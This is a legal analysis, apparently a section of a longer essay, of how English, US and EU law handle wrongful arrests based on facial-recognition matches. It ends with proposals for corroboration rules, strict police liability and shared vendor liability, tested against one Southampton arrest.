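In English law, whether an arrest is lawful depends first on what the arresting officer suspected and why. The leading case is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). Police in Northern Ireland arrested O'Hara in connection with a murder after a superior briefed the arresting officer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that both the suspicion and the grounds for it must be in the arresting officer's own mind. An order from a superior is not enough, but the officer may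 rely on what other people have told him, even if it later turns out to be false. O'Hara lost, although there was little evidence about what the briefing contained.

By the same reasoning, an officer cannot justify an arrest by saying only that the computer told him to make it. He needs to know what the output is and why it points to this person. If he does, a match could count much like an informant's tip. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer could give an officer reasonable grounds, even though the entry was wrong. Under *O'Hara*, then, an officer who honestly relies on a machine's mistake can still have reasonable grounds for an arrest.

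When someone sues for compensation for false imprisonment in England, the police must show that they had legal authority for the detention, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. But the claim fails if the officer had reasonable grounds and the arrest was necessary, even if the claimant was innocent.

Considering only the arresting officer's state of mind also creates a problem when several people work on a case. If an investigator has doubts about a match but leaves them out of the briefing, the arresting officer can reasonably suspect the wrong man. American courts deal with this better in one respect. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an arrest based on a police bulletin was unlawful because the officer who issued it had lacked probable cause.

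### Immunity and bad records in the United States

An American can sue an officer in federal court for an arrest without probable cause. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, the officer pays nothing unless earlier law had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. This disadvantages the first victims of a new technology, since few courts have ruled on it. In Reno, officer Richard Jager received immunity for an arrest that he now says should never have happened.

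The city does not automatically pay instead. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not simply because it employs the officer. Under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), poor training can count if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Jager's testimony that Reno police customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses may therefore help a plaintiff more against Reno than against him. If the officer has immunity and the plaintiff cannot prove a policy or custom, nobody pays damages, even if the court agrees that a violation took place.

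Two other Supreme Court cases concern arrests based on wrong records. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a Phoenix officer arrested Isaac Evans because a computer showed a warrant, and then found marijuana in his car. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but apparently court staff had not told the police. The justices allowed prosecutors to use the marijuana. They reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct and would do little to deter clerks. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no way of checking its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests.

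In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police made the mistake themselves. A county in Alabama still listed a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring that had been withdrawn five months earlier. Staff discovered the error within 15 minutes, but officers in the neighbouring county had already arrested him and found drugs and a gun. The justices again allowed the evidence, by five votes to four. They held that an isolated, negligent error did not justify excluding it, but that reckless or systemic errors might.

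Both men were carrying something illegal, and the dispute was about whether a jury could hear of it. A rule about excluding evidence does not help an innocent person who was carrying nothing illegal. Under the two cases, a defendant who does have evidence to exclude has a better argument if their lawyer can show that a face-matching system fails regularly than if the lawyer can show only a single mistake. Regular failure is hard to prove when the police keep no count of their errors.

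### Finding out why

Joh explains that police usually buy or lease their software, so a force may be unable to explain an output because the vendor treats the workings as a trade secret. *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin sentencing case, shows how far a court may tolerate this secrecy. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge who sent him to prison mentioned his high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company would not disclose how it weighed the factors.

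The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including its secrecy. The ruling is a poor model for arrests because a judge hears both sides before passing sentence, while an officer may act on an alert before the person has spoken, and sometimes has little else to go on.

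A New Jersey appeals court took a different view of face searches in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New York police had run a face search for a man who robbed a shop and suggested Francisco Arteaga's name. Two witnesses then picked him out of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to give his lawyers details of the search, including the software used, its error rates, any changes police had made to the image and the other candidates returned. The lawyers could use these details to argue that another candidate was the robber, or that police had led the witnesses to pick the wrong man. The decision does not bind courts outside New Jersey, and it came after Arteaga had spent years in custody.

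Neither ruling would help a person who never reaches court, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give them a right to have a bad decision changed. EU or national law can also restrict the right to an explanation, for example to protect an investigation. The right may have little practical effect on policing before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

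Courts in England presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A defendant therefore needs evidence of a fault, but the records that might contain it usually belong to the organisation that runs the computer. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that section, the presumption made it harder for sub-postmasters to challenge Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, which contributed to more than 900 wrongful convictions. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the rule.

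The presumption that a computer was working properly should matter less for face matches, which police treat as intelligence and seldom put before a jury. Face-matching software that works exactly as designed still returns strangers who look alike, so a court can presume that it worked and still have no reason to believe the match. The presumption is more dangerous for a speed reading or an automatic log, where saying that the computer worked is nearly the same as saying that the record is true.

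### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier to claim compensation from a manufacturer. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the claim is probably right.

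Wrongful detention by itself falls outside the directive. It covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to certain property, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. A man who spends ten hours in a cell and loses a day's pay would have no claim under the directive, though he might if he developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

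He would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A vendor would answer that it had disclosed an error rate and that police chose the threshold. The claim would also be against the manufacturer, not the police force that arrested him. The directive does not apply in Britain, where an older product liability law remains in force.

### Three proposals and one arrest

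Three changes to the law might close some of these gaps. The law could require police to give reasons, in an officer's own words, before they use any coercion. It could require a force to compensate everyone it detains because of a false match, whether or not anyone was at fault. A third change could make vendors pay part of that compensation. Alvi Choudhury's arrest in Southampton, for a burglary about 100 miles away, is a useful test of these changes because police deny that it was unlawful.

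Under the first proposal, the officers at Choudhury's door would have had to state a reason for suspecting him that did not come from the software. The rule would have to exclude the answer that another force wanted him and that he looked like the man on CCTV, because police compared the two faces only after the software had matched them. The officers could not have arrested him unless somebody had connected him to Milton Keynes in another way. They could still have asked him where he was that day and looked at the evidence of his work meetings.

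This goes further than O'Hara, under which a briefing about a match may be enough. It resembles Detroit's requirement for independent evidence, except that the officer who uses force, and not just the investigator who wrote the file, must know the evidence. The drawback is that some guilty people would learn of the investigation and have time to hide stolen goods. A police force might also need an exception for immediate danger. Officers might memorise a suitable sentence, so supervisors would have to compare the stated reasons with the evidence in the file.

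Cardoso writes that both decisions and liability must rest with a human. On its own, the first proposal could make the arresting officer liable, even though that officer may know less than anyone else involved. The proposal should therefore be used only to decide whether the arrest is lawful, and the police force should pay if it is not.

Strict liability would compensate Choudhury without a dispute about what anyone reasonably suspected. Thames Valley Police, which asked for the arrest, would pay because the match was wrong and he lost nearly ten hours. The law would have to define precisely when compensation is due, since police release many suspects who may be guilty. One option is to pay whenever the evidence shows that the match identified the wrong person. Someone outside the force should decide this, because a force that had to pay for each mistake it admitted would have a reason to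 admit fewer.

Supporters of strict liability also hope that it would make police more careful. That depends on how much a wrongful arrest costs the force and how much it costs to prevent one. In the earlier example of 1,000 matches, the reviewer approved 872, of which 8 were wrong. Suppose police would otherwise arrest all 872 people, and that looking for corroboration would cost £100 a case and prevent all 8 wrongful arrests. The enquiries would cost £87,200, or £10,900 for each wrongful arrest prevented. A force that cared only about money would make them only if each wrongful arrest cost it more than that.

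English courts have tended to award less for a short detention. Guidelines from *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997) suggested about £500 for the first hour and £3,000 for a full day, which courts have since adjusted for inflation. At £5,000 each, eight wrongful arrests would cost £40,000, less than half the cost of the enquiries. Legal fees and wasted custody time would narrow the gap, but a careless force might still find it cheaper to pay compensation than to make the enquiries. The enquiries would be far cheaper if each wrongful arrest cost the $300,000 that Detroit paid Robert Williams. Strict liability at English rates would compensate people like Choudhury, but it should not replace a rule requiring corroboration.

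Shared vendor liability is harder to apply to his case. The vendor built the biased software, but police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year before his arrest, and they controlled the threshold. The police should therefore pay most of the compensation, unless the vendor concealed something or the software performed worse than promised.

That suggests a workable way to divide the cost. A vendor could publish the false-match rate for each threshold and demographic group, measured on images as poor as those police normally use. The vendor would pay its share when errors exceeded those rates, and the force would pay for errors within them. Vendors would then have a reason to test honestly, because understating their error rates would cost them money. They would probably charge more, so police budgets would bear part of the cost. Forces would also have to count their errors reliably,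 which many British forces do not yet do.

The first proposal is the only one that could have kept Choudhury out of the cell, so it deserves priority. Strict liability should support it, because officers will sometimes state a sound reason for suspecting an innocent person. Under the present rule, that person bears all the harm from a search that police ran for everyone's benefit. Vendors should contribute where their product fell short of what they promised, but Choudhury should be able to claim the full amount from the police, who could then recover the vendor's share. Otherwise he could win his case and still wait years for payment while the police and the vendor argued about a threshold.
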